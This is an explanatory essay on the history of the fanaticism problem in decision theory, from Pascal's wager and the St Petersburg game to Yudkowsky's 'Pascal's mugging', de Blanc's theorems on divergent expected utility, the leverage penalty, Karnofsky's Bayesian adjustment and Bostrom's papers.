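# How the fanaticism problem moved from online forums into academic decision theory

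## The problem and the ideas it uses

The fanaticism problem is a question in decision theory, the study of how to choose when one cannot be sure what will happen. The question is whether a chance of an enormous good can be a better choice than a modest good that is certain, however small the chance. Versions of the problem go back to Blaise Pascal and to eighteenth-century mathematicians. The modern discussion began in 2007, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, published a case he called "Pascal's mugging". Philosophers have since defined the problem exactly and proved theorems about it.

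Suppose a donor can fund one of two projects. The first will certainly save one life. The second has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of bringing 10¹⁰³ good lives into existence, and will otherwise achieve nothing. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, describes a similar choice between bednets against malaria and speculative research on computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that might one day sustain vast numbers of happy simulated minds. Since 10¹⁰⁰ is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, a donor who funds the research will almost certainly let someone die and achieve nothing.

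The standard way to compare such options is by expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, and add up the results. If a life created counts for as much as a life saved (an assumption that some moral theories reject), the sums are short:

- Safe bet: 1 × 1 = 1
- Long shot: 10⁻¹⁰⁰ × 10¹⁰³ + (1 − 10⁻¹⁰⁰) × 0 = 1,000

By this measure the long shot is a thousand times better. However unlikely it becomes, a large enough prize would still make it better than the safe bet. The introductory article *Tiny probabilities of great value* reaches the same conclusion step by step. Charity A saves one person for certain, and Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000, which is 10 lives in expectation. Many people would choose B. But Charity C, with a 0.1% chance of saving 10,000, also saves 10 in expectation, and so does Charity Z, with a 10⁻²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷. Anyone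 who prefers B to A purely because of the expected number of lives has the same reason to prefer Z to A.

Fanaticism is the general thesis behind these verdicts. In Wilkinson's version, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is some finite value V such that a gamble that yields V with probability ε, and 0 otherwise, is better than getting v for certain.

The definition fixes the probability and the sure good first, and then lets the prize be as large as it needs to be. So a fanatic in this sense can turn down any particular long shot, including the donor's, because the prize is too small. But a fanatic must accept that, however low the probability, some finite prize would be large enough. The zero in the definition is only a point on a scale, so it can stand for a world that already contains billions of happy people, or for one full of suffering, as long as the differences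 between the outcomes are in the right proportion.

### Value, utility and bounded utility

Anyone who ranks options by expected value and thinks that value has no upper limit must accept Fanaticism, because a probability ε of getting V has a higher expected value than a certain v whenever V is greater than v/ε. The second condition is easy to meet, since if the value of a world is the total value of the lives in it, each additional equally good life adds the same amount. Wilkinson points out that many rival views have the same consequence. Someone who cares about average wellbeing, for instance, can replace the vast population with a single life that is happy for long enough.

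A utility function gives each outcome a number, its utility, and an agent who follows expected utility theory picks the option with the highest expected utility. Better outcomes should get higher numbers, but the numbers need not rise in proportion to value, so expected utility is a looser idea than expected value. If utility is the square root of the number of lives, for example, the sure life still scores 1, but the long shot's score drops from 1,000 to about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁹, and the donor should buy bednets.

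That is only a reprieve. If the prize grows to 10²⁰⁴ lives, its square root is 10¹⁰², and the long shot scores 100. Square roots grow slowly, but they do grow without end, so an agent with this utility function is a fanatic too. To escape, the function has to have a ceiling. Bounded utility is utility that can never pass some fixed limit, however good or bad the outcome. One simple function with a limit of 1 is u(x) = x / (x + 1,000), where x is the number of lives:

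| Lives (x) | 1 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 999,000 | 10¹⁰³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility u(x) | 0.000999 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.999 | just under 1 |

With this function the long shot can never score more than 10⁻¹⁰⁰, whatever the prize, while the sure life scores about 0.001, so the safe bet wins easily. Awkwardly, it also wins in less exotic cases. A 1 in 1,001 chance of saving any number of people, even all of humanity, scores worse than saving one person for certain. Replacing the 1,000 in the formula with a billion lowers that cut-off to roughly one in a billion, but no choice of constant removes it.

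### Pascal's wager and the St Petersburg game

Pascal's wager is the oldest well-known argument in which a huge payoff swamps a small probability. Pascal set it out in the *Pensées*, a collection of notes that he never finished. He did not try to prove that God exists. He argued that believing is the best bet, given that one must bet one way or the other. In the modern reconstruction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, salvation has infinite utility and every other outcome has some finite utility f₁, f₂ or f₃. If p is the probability that God exists, then:

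- Wager for God: p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f₁ = ∞
- Wager against God: p × f₂ + (1 − p) × f₃, which is finite

The value of p makes no difference as long as it is above zero. Pascal first set p at one half, as in a coin toss, and then saw that his argument didn't need that value.

The St Petersburg game produces an infinite expectation from prizes that are all finite. A fair coin is tossed until it first lands heads, and if that happens on toss n the player wins 2ⁿ dollars. The expected value is

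½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

Each further toss adds one dollar to the expected value, however unlikely the toss is, so a player who goes by expected value should pay any finite fee for a single game. Yet three times in four the prize is $4 or less, and the chance of winning more than $1,000 is 1 in 512. If the game were limited to thirty tosses, its expected value would be just $30, even with a top prize of more than $1 billion.

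The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli raised the puzzle in a letter of 1713, using a die. His correspondent, Pierre Rémond de Montmort, replied that such problems were not difficult, but he did not work out the sum. Gabriel Cramer of Geneva replaced the die with a coin in 1728, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*.

### The early remedies

Cramer's letter also contained two solutions. The first was to cap the worth of money. He wrote that twenty million coins are worth no more than ten million to a sensible person. The second was to let the worth of money rise with the square root of the amount, which makes his version of the game, where the prizes start at one coin, worth the same as receiving about 2.9 coins for certain.

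Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli independently reached a similar idea in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*. He published it in 1738 in the journal of the Petersburg academy, from which the game takes its name. He starts with a pauper who holds a lottery ticket that is equally likely to pay nothing or 20,000 ducats. The pauper would do well to sell it for 9,000 ducats, and a rich man would do well to buy it at that price, so they cannot both be following the same rule based only on money. Bernoulli concluded that a gain should be valued by its utility to the person who receives it.

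He then supposed that a small gain dx brings utility in inverse proportion to the wealth x a person already has, so dy = b dx/x, where b is a constant. Adding up these small gains from a starting fortune a gives y = b log(x/a). This curve is concave, meaning it flattens as wealth grows, so a fair bet lowers a player's expected utility. A player with 100 ducats who stakes 50 on a fair coin toss holds a prospect worth √(50 × 150), or about 87 ducats, so agreeing to play is equivalent to losing about 13.

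A logarithmic utility function gives the original St Petersburg game a finite expected utility. If a prize of 2ⁿ dollars has utility n, the expected utility is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + … = 2, which is the utility of $4. But in 1934 Karl Menger showed that larger prizes bring the paradox back. If the prizes are $4, $16, $256, $65,536 and so on, each the square of the last, their utilities are 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and the expected utility is infinite again. Large enough prizes have the same effect with any utility function that has no upper bound, so the economist Kenneth Arrow, around 1970, held that a rational agent's utility function has to be bounded.

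Others proposed ignoring outcomes that are improbable enough. Wilkinson names Jean le Rond d'Alembert, in 1761, and the naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon, in 1777, as early advocates of this approach. According to *Singular Errors of Mr. d'Alembert*, a hostile reply of 1801, d'Alembert held more broadly that the principles of the probability calculus seem defective when applied to nature.

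Buffon treated any probability of 1 in 10,000 or less as zero. He observed that a healthy man of 56 has no fear of dying within the next day, although the mortality tables put the odds against it at only 10,189 to 1. Under his rule, only the first thirteen tosses of the St Petersburg game count, so the game is worth $13 and the donor's long shot is worth nothing. Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca (2010), in *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'*, note that Nicolaus Bernoulli had used the same idea in a letter of 1728. They also describe how Buffon had a child play the game 2,048 times, which may be the first statistical experiment on record. The average prize was just under 5 écus.

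Buffon's threshold has two obvious weaknesses. First, the fact that 56-year-old men ignore a risk doesn't prove that they are right to ignore it. Second, for some events, every possible outcome is improbable. A shuffled deck of cards can end up in about 8 × 10⁶⁷ different orders, each with a probability far below the threshold, yet one of them must occur. Philosophers have nonetheless revived both the threshold and the ceiling in recent years, in more careful forms.

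### Stochastic dominance

All these remedies depend on a contestable choice of curve, ceiling or cut-off. Stochastic dominance is a more modest principle that requires no such choice. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some level it is more likely to. *Tiny probabilities of great value* illustrates this with two gambles. Gamble A is equally likely to save one life or three, and gamble B is equally likely to save one life or two, so A dominates B.

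| Chance of saving | At least 1 life | At least 2 lives | At least 3 lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Gamble B | 100% | 50% | 0% |

A is at least as good as B in every column and better in the last, so A dominates B. This conclusion requires knowing only that three lives are better than two, not by how much. An agent whose utility function always rises with value will therefore prefer A, whether or not the function is bounded.

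The principle can also rank some options that expected value cannot. A St Petersburg game and a version with every prize a dollar smaller both have infinite expected value, but the original dominates the smaller one. Dominance cannot rank the donor's two projects, though, because the safe bet is far more likely to achieve at least one life's worth of good, while the long shot is more likely, by 10⁻¹⁰⁰, to achieve at least two.

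### Why finite payoffs matter

A person can reject Pascal's wager without taking any view on small probabilities, because the infinite payoff raises other objections. The most familiar is that there are many possible gods. Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could reason the same way, and if each faith promises an infinite reward, expected utility gives no reason to choose one over another. If some god would also infinitely punish people who take the wager, its expected utility contains ∞ − ∞, which is undefined.

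Antony Duff and Alan Hájek found another fault in Pascal's argument, which is that its premises don't single out wagering for God as the thing to do. Someone who tosses a coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads also has an infinite expectation, since half of infinity is infinity. So does someone who ignores Pascal and goes out for a hamburger, if there is some small chance that they will end up believing in God anyway.

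The infinite prize also faces a technical objection, because it violates the continuity condition in standard axiom systems for expected utility. Under this condition, if C is better than B, and B is better than A, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. But a gamble between salvation and nothing is better than a sure dollar if it gives any chance of salvation, and worse if it gives none, so no such gamble is exactly as good as the dollar.

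The donor's long shot has none of these defects. Tossing a coin to decide whether to fund the research has an expected value of ½ × 1,000 + ½ × 1 = 500.5, which is less than the 1,000 from funding it outright. Adding a 1 in 10¹⁰¹ chance that the research would backfire and prevent 10¹⁰³ good lives lowers the expected value of funding it by 100, to 900, which is still a well-defined number. Continuity also holds, because a 1 in 10¹⁰³ chance of the prize is exactly as good as saving one life.

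Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, show that the wager itself can be repaired in this way. Pascal's readers are finite in number, so among those who give God's existence some positive probability there is a lowest one. A large enough finite reward will outweigh everything else even at that probability, and hence at all the higher ones. They add that the continuity condition is compatible with utilities that are all finite but have no ceiling. (It does force a ceiling on an agent who must also rank gambles with infinitely many prizes, since any unbounded utility function can supply the prizes for a St Petersburg game. But the donor's gamble has only two outcomes.)

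In Pascal's mugging, a stranger with no evidence promises something vast in return for a small payment. This case also needs only finite stakes. Rival possibilities still count in such cases, but they cancel only if their probabilities and payoffs happen to balance. Anyone who hopes to resist the stranger by arguing that they cancel has to explain what the probabilities are and where they come from.

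## The forum version: how should a reasoning machine assign probabilities?

Pascal's mugging began as a question about artificial intelligence. A machine that learns from evidence by Bayes' rule needs a prior, a probability for each hypothesis before any evidence comes in. In *Pascal's Mugging*, posted on the blog Overcoming Bias in October, Yudkowsky (2007) argued that a leading formal method for setting a prior would go badly wrong in a machine that maximises expected utility.

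### Stakes that outrun probabilities

The method for assigning probabilities is the Solomonoff prior, which goes back to a 1964 paper by Ray Solomonoff. It treats each hypothesis as a computer program and gives it a probability of about 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates its predictions. This is a formal version of Occam's razor, since each extra bit halves the probability. A hypothesis that takes 20 bits to describe starts at 1 in 1,048,576, and one that takes 332 bits starts at about 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

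Only the length of the program counts, not its running time or memory use. Some very short programs produce enormous numbers. Yudkowsky illustrated this with the computer scientist Donald Knuth's arrow notation, in which a single arrow stands for exponentiation and each further arrow means repeating the previous operation.

| Number | Construction | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 3↑3 | 3 × 3 × 3 | 27 |
| 3↑↑3 | 3↑(3↑3) | 7,625,597,484,987 |
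| 3↑↑↑3 | 3↑↑(3↑↑3) | a tower of exponents 7,625,597,484,987 threes high |
| 3↑↑↑↑3 | 3↑↑↑(3↑↑↑3) | too large to picture even as a tower |

Each new row adds only a few bits to the program, so the probability falls by a modest factor while the number explodes.

In Yudkowsky's story, a stranger asks for five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. Yudkowsky grants that this claim is more complicated than it sounds, since a full description would have to include an outer universe with vast computing power and the stranger's connection to it. Its prior probability is therefore extremely small. But even if that probability were a decimal point followed by as many zeros as there are characters in the Bible and then a 1, multiplying it by 3↑↑↑↑3 would still give a number that is, for all practical purposes, 3↑↑↑↑3.

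Merely astronomical stakes do not have this effect. In *Pascal's Muggle*, a later post on the same problem, Yudkowsky (2013) considered an offer to save a googol (10¹⁰⁰) lives. A sceptic can reply that the stranger's story would take more than 332 bits to write out, which makes it improbable enough to cancel the prize. For the same reply to work against an offer of a googolplex lives (10 to the power of a googol), the story would have to take about a googol bits, and it plainly doesn't. Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging*, a 2009 dialogue for a philosophy journal, used a prize of only 10¹⁸ days of happiness. Yudkowsky thought this too small to show the problem, since he would readily give such a story a probability below 1 in 10¹⁸.

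### A machine that cannot laugh it off

Yudkowsky expected most people to laugh and refuse to pay, assuming that the mugger was a philosopher out for some quick money. He was worried about an AI that used some limited version of Solomonoff's method and took the results at face value. A human servant can ignore an absurd instruction, but a program has nothing separate from its code that could overrule it. "An AI is its code," Yudkowsky wrote. If someone tried the mugging on such a machine as a joke, a tiny probability of 3↑↑↑↑3 deaths could outweigh the fate of the Earth in its calculations.

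He then asked what standard he was using when he called this result absurd, since he would have no grounds for complaint if Solomonoff's method defined correct reasoning. He said he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than hand over the money, and that if he could formalise whatever led him to that judgement, he might have an answer. He had discussed a variant of the problem with Nick Hay, Peter de Blanc and Marcello Herreshoff in the summer of 2006, but they had not found a satisfactory solution. He ended the post by putting the question to any analytic philosophers reading it.

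He considered penalising programs that need a lot of time or memory as one fix. This would shrink the probability of 3↑↑↑↑3 simulated people but also favour the hypothesis that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, because a backdrop takes much less computing than real galaxies do.

Several readers replied that the possibilities cancel out. The mugger might kill the people even after getting the money, or only because of it, and typing a random string of letters might just as well cause a catastrophe in some outer universe. Yudkowsky answered that the probabilities need not be exactly equal. If they differ by 2 to the power of minus a googolplex, the difference multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3 is still roughly 3↑↑↑↑3. In *Pascal's Muggle* he added that even perfectly balanced priors would not stay balanced once the mugger spoke, because a mugger who means to kill people is not exactly as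 likely to promise to save them as one who means to save them.

Another reader proposed that the credibility of a threat falls faster than its size grows. The reader would give a threat to kill a thousand people about a tenth of the concern they would give a threat to kill one, and would ignore a threat to kill a million. This is a sensible way to treat human threats, but it is much harder to defend as a general rule about probability. Yudkowsky's counterexample was the physicists who had to work out whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. They could not skip the calculation by assuming that so large a disaster must be improbable.

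Some suggested refusing on principle, because paying would attract more muggers. But one commenter pointed out that the problem arises even without a mugger, because anyone can wonder whether their next ordinary action will decide the fate of 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The problem comes from the prior probability assigned to such possibilities.

### De Blanc's theorems

Peter de Blanc, one of the participants in the 2006 conversations, turned this into a theorem. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, treats the environment as an unknown function from whole numbers to whole numbers. The agent's action is an input, the result is an output, and the agent has a utility for each output. So far it has tried only finitely many inputs. He makes three assumptions:

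- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits its data.
- These probabilities have a computable floor. Given a hypothesis's position in a numbered list of programs, one can calculate a positive number that its probability never falls below.
- Utility is unbounded, and its absolute value is always at least as great as some unbounded computable function. Any unbounded utility function that a computer can calculate meets this condition.

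It follows that the expected utility of every untried action is undefined. The proof uses the fact that the outputs of halting programs outrun every computable function:

1. Let B(n) be the largest output that any of the first n programs produces, leaving out those that never halt. Suppose some computable function F were always greater than B. Then one could write a program that finds its own number m in the list and outputs F(m). Since B(m) is at least as large as that program's output, B(m) ≥ F(m), which is a contradiction. A small extension of this argument shows that B exceeds any given computable function infinitely often.
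2. Turn each program into a hypothesis about the environment. The hypothesis matches all the data so far, and for any new action it predicts an outcome whose utility is at least as large, in absolute value, as the program's output.
3. This conversion is mechanical and the probabilities have a computable floor. So there is a computable function q(n) at least as large as 1/p for every hypothesis built from the first n programs, where p is the hypothesis's probability.
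4. By step 1, B(n) exceeds q(n) infinitely often. Each time, the program with the record output yields a hypothesis whose utility is greater than 1/p, so its probability times its utility is more than 1 in absolute value.

A sum with infinitely many terms of at least that size does not converge. The St Petersburg game also adds infinitely many terms of 1, but those terms are all positive, so the total is at least well defined as infinity. Here some terms may be hugely positive and others hugely negative. The result holds for every new action, so the agent cannot compare paying the mugger with refusing, or either of them with any other new action.

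*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extended the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. The agent now chooses between policies, and its utility depends on its whole infinite sequence of perceptions. If utility has no upper limit, in a sense that a program can verify, the expected utility of any policy is either infinite or undefined. If utility has no lower limit either, the expected utility is undefined. De Blanc wrote the paper in association with the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Yudkowsky had co-founded and which by then worked on the safety of advanced AI.

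He thought his most questionable assumption was that utility depends on perceptions, which he compared to caring about how one perceives family and friends instead of about the people themselves. The second theorem does not cover an agent that cares about the world directly, though such an agent may still have divergent sums. He also suggested using a utility function that no program can compute, or assigning zero probability to some computable environments. He thought the simplest solution was a bounded utility function, which guarantees convergence.

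Readers of LessWrong, the forum that grew out of Overcoming Bias, raised several objections to the theorem. One reader tried to construct a counterexample by choosing possible worlds in which an unbounded utility function had a finite expectation. The counterexample failed because, under the theorem's assumptions, the agent cannot choose its possible worlds and must include every computable function that fits the data, even the hypothesis that the laws of physics hold at all times except on 21 October 2011. The reader conceded the point. Anyone who thinks this is too open-minded has a reason to reject the first assumption.

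A sharper criticism concerned the computable floor, which requires a number for every position in the list, even where nobody can tell whether the program there ever halts. One commenter thought people could easily oversell a result that depended on such an odd condition. The ordinary Solomonoff prior does satisfy it, though, since 2 to the power of minus a program's length is easy to calculate whether or not the program halts.

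Others dismissed the subject as fantasy mathematics, arguing that the universe is finite and will eventually run down. That argument would help an agent that was certain of this, but de Blanc's agent gives some probability to every computable alternative, including those in which our physics is wrong.

### Bounded utility and ignored probabilities

Neel Krishnaswami had already defended bounded utility in the comments on *Pascal's Mugging*, citing a 1999 result by the philosopher Vann McGee. If an agent has unbounded utilities and thinks that infinitely many states of the world are possible, someone can construct a "Dutch book" against it, a set of bets that it will accept and that together guarantee a loss. Krishnaswami added that bounding utilities loses no expressive power, because replacing each utility f with f/(f + 1) keeps all the outcomes in the same order and the numbers below 1.

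It keeps the outcomes in order, but like any ceiling on utility, it can reverse choices between ordinary gambles. On the original scale, a 50% chance of utility 4 has an expected utility of 2, which beats a certain utility of 1. After the change, the gamble's expected utility is 0.4, and it loses to the certain option at 0.5.

Yudkowsky responded to the St Petersburg game by pointing out that the casino has finite resources, so one can put the limit in one's picture of the world and leave one's values unchanged. This works for casinos but not for an agent with a Solomonoff prior, which gives some probability to worlds with resources of every finite size. He was also unwilling to accept that very large harms differ little in importance. When a commenter remarked that killing 3↑↑↑↑↑3 puppies doesn't feel much worse than killing 3↑↑↑↑3, he awarded the commenter a mock prize for "scope insensitivity",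 the failure to respond to differences in scale. But an agent with bounded utility has to treat sufficiently large harms as almost equally bad, because once its utility is close to the lower bound, further harm can reduce it only slightly.

Formal models of ideal agents have tended to include a ceiling on utility anyway. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent and de Blanc's main example, usually adds up rewards from a finite set, discounted so that the total is finite. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to a much wider class of utility functions, but requires them to be continuous so that a best policy exists. Roughly, continuity means that a long enough opening stretch of a history determines its utility to within any chosen margin. The space of possible histories is compact, and a continuous function on a compact space is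 bounded, so these agents' utilities have a ceiling too.

In 2007, two commenters proposed changing how an agent counts people. Michael Vassar suggested giving any number of identical lives the same value as one. Since there are far fewer than 3↑↑↑↑3 possible distinct humans, this shrinks the threat, but the mugger can restate it in units of whatever else the listener thinks bad. Wei Dai suggested giving more weight to people who take less information to locate in their universe, so that the total would not grow faster than the probabilities shrink. Yudkowsky asked whether his life would then become more valuable if he put a giant arrow in orbit pointing at himself. Dai agreed that it would, and said the arrow would raise the value of everyone near Yudkowsky by almost as much.

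Forum users also revived Buffon's old remedy of ignoring very small probabilities. A reader of the original post argued that maximising expected value makes sense because wins and losses average out over many plays, which takes roughly 1/p plays for a prize with probability p. If nobody could ever play that many times, the reader argued, the average is irrelevant and the player is accepting a near-certain loss. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a 2015 forum post, similarly argued that such gambles violate an implicit assumption of expected utility theory, but admitted that the cut-off would still be a little arbitrary.

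A cut-off would at least give de Blanc's sum a value. If the threshold is one in a million, at most a million rival hypotheses can meet it, because probabilities add up to 1, and a sum of a million finite terms is finite. However, the cut-off has the same problem here as with the shuffled deck. The hypothesis that the mugger will kill some huge number of people might be above the threshold, while every hypothesis that specifies the exact number is below it.

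### The leverage penalty

Robin Hanson, the economist who founded Overcoming Bias, proposed changing the prior. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, he suggested that when a vast number of people are at risk, their fate is barely correlated with what any random person claims to be able to do. Yudkowsky saw the strength of this argument only after Vassar remarked that it was easy to prove.

In a world of N people, only a few can each control what happens to all the others. So someone who knows only that they are one of the N should put their chance of being one of those few at around 1/N. Yudkowsky later named this discount the leverage penalty. If a mugger claims to control N lives, the expected number at stake is N × 1/N = 1 before any other discount, and naming a bigger number doesn't raise it.

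*Pascal's Muggle* is mainly about what goes wrong when a reasoner assigns extremely small prior probabilities to claims about enormous stakes. The title borrows the Harry Potter word for people without magic, who fail to notice magic around them. A stranger offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars, and the Muggle refuses, citing a prior of one in a googolplex. The stranger then tears open the sky, and the Muggle still refuses. To overcome such a prior, a person would need about a googol bits of evidence. Even at a million bits per second, human senses take in only about 3 × 10¹⁵ bits in a century, and the chance that the person's neurons had faked the experience would always be greater than one in a googolplex.

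The penalty also interferes with ordinary science. Suppose a physicist finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. If the equations also imply that our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people, then people alive today can affect a googolplex lives by surviving or failing to survive. The Muggle must therefore reject the equations, however well they fit the data. This objection is more serious than the one about the torn sky because the evidence is ordinary.

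Yudkowsky found that the penalty behaves better than this if the agent updates on the evidence and then acts on expected value. Say the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely if the stranger is telling the truth. The probability that the stranger is truthful rises from 1/N to 10⁹/N, so the expected number of lives saved is 10⁹/N × N, or a billion, and the agent pays. The agent's response depends on the strength of the evidence, not on the size of N.

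The penalty is easy to overcome when the stakes are on the scale of the visible universe. Yudkowsky assumed that our descendants might achieve roughly 10⁸⁰ centuries of life and that there have been 10¹¹ humans so far. He put the prior probability that so few people hold such influence at about 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that prior takes 226 bits of evidence, and a person gets far more by looking around a room on Earth, provided that not too many simulated or deluded minds are having the same experience.

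He was still uneasy about an agent that hands over five dollars while saying that the chance of this doing any good is 10⁹ in 3↑↑↑3. He thought that if the sky really opened, he would decide his original probability had been a mistake. He defended doing this for reasoners with limited computing power, who cannot work out all the implications of their beliefs in advance, although a strict Bayesian cannot do it. On this view, the mugger has to produce the evidence, not just ask someone to imagine it.

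Another defect of the leverage penalty is that, used alone, it leaves the total expected number of lives saved infinite. If the probability of being able to save N people is 1/N, that hypothesis contributes one expected life, and so do the hypotheses about N + 1 people, N + 2 people and so on. Yudkowsky therefore combined it with Solomonoff's penalty. A hypothesis that takes K bits to describe then contributes 2⁻ᴷ × 1/N × N = 2⁻ᴷ, and these contributions add up to no more than 1.

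De Blanc's theorem doesn't apply to this combination because the combination has no computable floor. To set a floor for a hypothesis, the agent would need an upper limit on the number of people involved, and no general method can find one before the program has run. Yudkowsky called the proposal his best current idea for the prior of an actual AI. He first described the problem as semi-open, then edited the post to say "wide-open".

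The approach still has supporters. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a site for people who want to do as much good as possible), defends extreme confidence that the mugger is lying or mistaken. It concedes that giving larger stakes a lower prior probability would not rule out every long shot.

### Karnofsky's adjustment

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reached a similar conclusion through a practical dispute with donors who chose charities by multiplying rough guesses together and taking the result literally. GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011) starts with a choice between a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second. To handle such cases,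 the beer-rating site BeerAdvocate in effect added ten reviews at the average score of 3.66 to every beer's total. The same formula would give the first restaurant 3.97 and the second 4.70.

Karnofsky treated charities, and muggers, in the same way. Suppose experience suggests that the value of one's actions follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Now someone estimates that an action is worth X, but the estimate is so rough that its error has a standard deviation of X as well. Dario Amodei, later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics. Bayes' rule averages the prior and the estimate, giving each a weight of one over its variance:

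(0 × 1 + X × 1/X²) / (1 + 1/X²) = X / (1 + X²)

Karnofsky contrasted this with the seemingly cautious method of assuming a 99.99% chance that the estimate is worthless and multiplying it by 0.0001.

| Claimed value X | After Karnofsky's adjustment | After a flat 99.99% discount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | about 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | about 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | about 0.000001 | 100 |

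A big enough claim will always overcome the flat discount, even though the discount looks severe. Under the Bayesian adjustment, claims larger than 1 become less persuasive as they grow. Karnofsky thought this matched common sense, since a threat to harm one person should carry more weight than a threat to harm 100, and far more than a threat to harm 3↑↑↑3. The following year he criticised the Singularity Institute's case for donations.

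One of the two assumptions behind this result is that the error grows in proportion to the claim. If the error had a standard deviation of 1 regardless of the claim's size, the adjusted value would be X/2, which rises without limit. The assumption is reasonable for a stranger's unsupported claim, and it still allows good evidence to change the agent's mind.

The other assumption is that the prior has thin tails, meaning that extreme values are extremely rare. In a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the chance of a value above 10 is about 1 in 10²³. If the chance of a value of at least X instead fell only in proportion to 1/√X, then with the same rough estimate the adjusted value would grow roughly as √X, and the mugger could again win by naming a larger number. The Solomonoff prior has much heavier tails than this, because short programs can specify vast quantities. An AI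 that used it would have to change its prior before it could adopt Karnofsky's answer.

Toby Ord, a philosopher and co-founder of the charity group Giving What We Can, raised this in the comments. He agreed that donors should adjust their estimates using a prior, but said that in the mugger's case the correct distribution was neither normal nor log-normal (a skewed curve in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve). Karnofsky replied that these curves were a more reasonable approximation in such cases than Ord seemed to think, and that most of his own arguments did not depend on them. The advice about charities may well not depend on them, but the formula for the mugger needs the thin tails.

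## How the question entered philosophy journals

Yudkowsky ended his post by putting the question to any analytic philosophers who were reading. Within two years, Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, published a journal article on it. The blog was only one of several starting points for the academic literature, because other philosophers were already working independently on related puzzles. The word "fanaticism" came from one of those puzzles.

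### Bostrom's dialogue

Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* fills three pages of the July 2009 issue of *Analysis*, a journal of short philosophical papers. In a dark alley, Pascal meets a mugger who has forgotten to bring a gun. The mugger asks for Pascal's wallet and promises to return the next day with ten times its value. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep this promise at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the wallet's value. Pascal replies that he thinks the mugger is much less likely to deliver such a large sum.

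One reader of Yudkowsky's post had made the same reply, that bigger claims are less credible. Bostrom's mugger gets round it by changing the order of the questions. He claims to have magical powers, and asks how likely it is that he has them and will use them to keep any promise he might make, however extravagant. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. Only then does the mugger name the prize. Pascal values the money in his wallet at one happy day of life, so a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would be an exactly fair exchange. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion. Pascal's expected gain, in happy days, is

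10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99

Pascal admits that he can't find a flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet. To stand by his first reply, he would have had to assign the mugger's claim a probability of zero, or argue that promising such a huge prize is evidence that the mugger is lying.

In Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal says that his utility function is unbounded, that 2,000 happy days are twice as good as 1,000, and that he rejects both risk aversion and any discount for the future. Near the end he wonders whether infinite values have confused him, and the mugger assures him that a mugger's powers are "strictly finite". The dialogue involves no computer program or Solomonoff prior, which made the problem accessible to philosophers who had no interest in artificial intelligence. Bostrom's mugger also offers extra life to Pascal himself, whereas Yudkowsky's threatened other people.

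In the paper's only footnote, Bostrom wrote that various people had recently discussed related scenarios informally and that Yudkowsky had named the problem in a post on Overcoming Bias. Bostrom gave the post's web address but did not say who first thought of the problem. He also thanked Toby Ord and Rebecca Roache for comments.

### Where the word came from

The dialogue does not contain the word "fanaticism", which comes from Bostrom's *Infinite Ethics*. He began drafting that paper in 2003 and published it in *Analysis and Metaphysics* in 2011. The paper is about a different problem. If the universe is infinite, it probably already contains infinitely much good and bad, and no finite act can change the totals. LessWrong's wiki page *Infinities in ethics* gives the example of saving the whales, since there will be infinitely many whales whether or not anyone saves them.

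One proposed solution is a rule that ranks acts first by how they change the chances of infinite good and infinite bad. Bostrom objected that, under such a rule, raising the probability of an infinite good by less than a trillionth of one per cent would justify destroying a million human species. He called this "the fanaticism problem". He also mentioned a finite version, in which a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe outweighs everything else if enough people are at risk, but he used the name for the infinite case.

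It is unclear whether the 2003 draft already contained the phrase. If it did, the phrase is four years older than Yudkowsky's post, but it referred to a different problem. Yudkowsky asked about "finite forms of Pascal's Wager" from his first paragraph.

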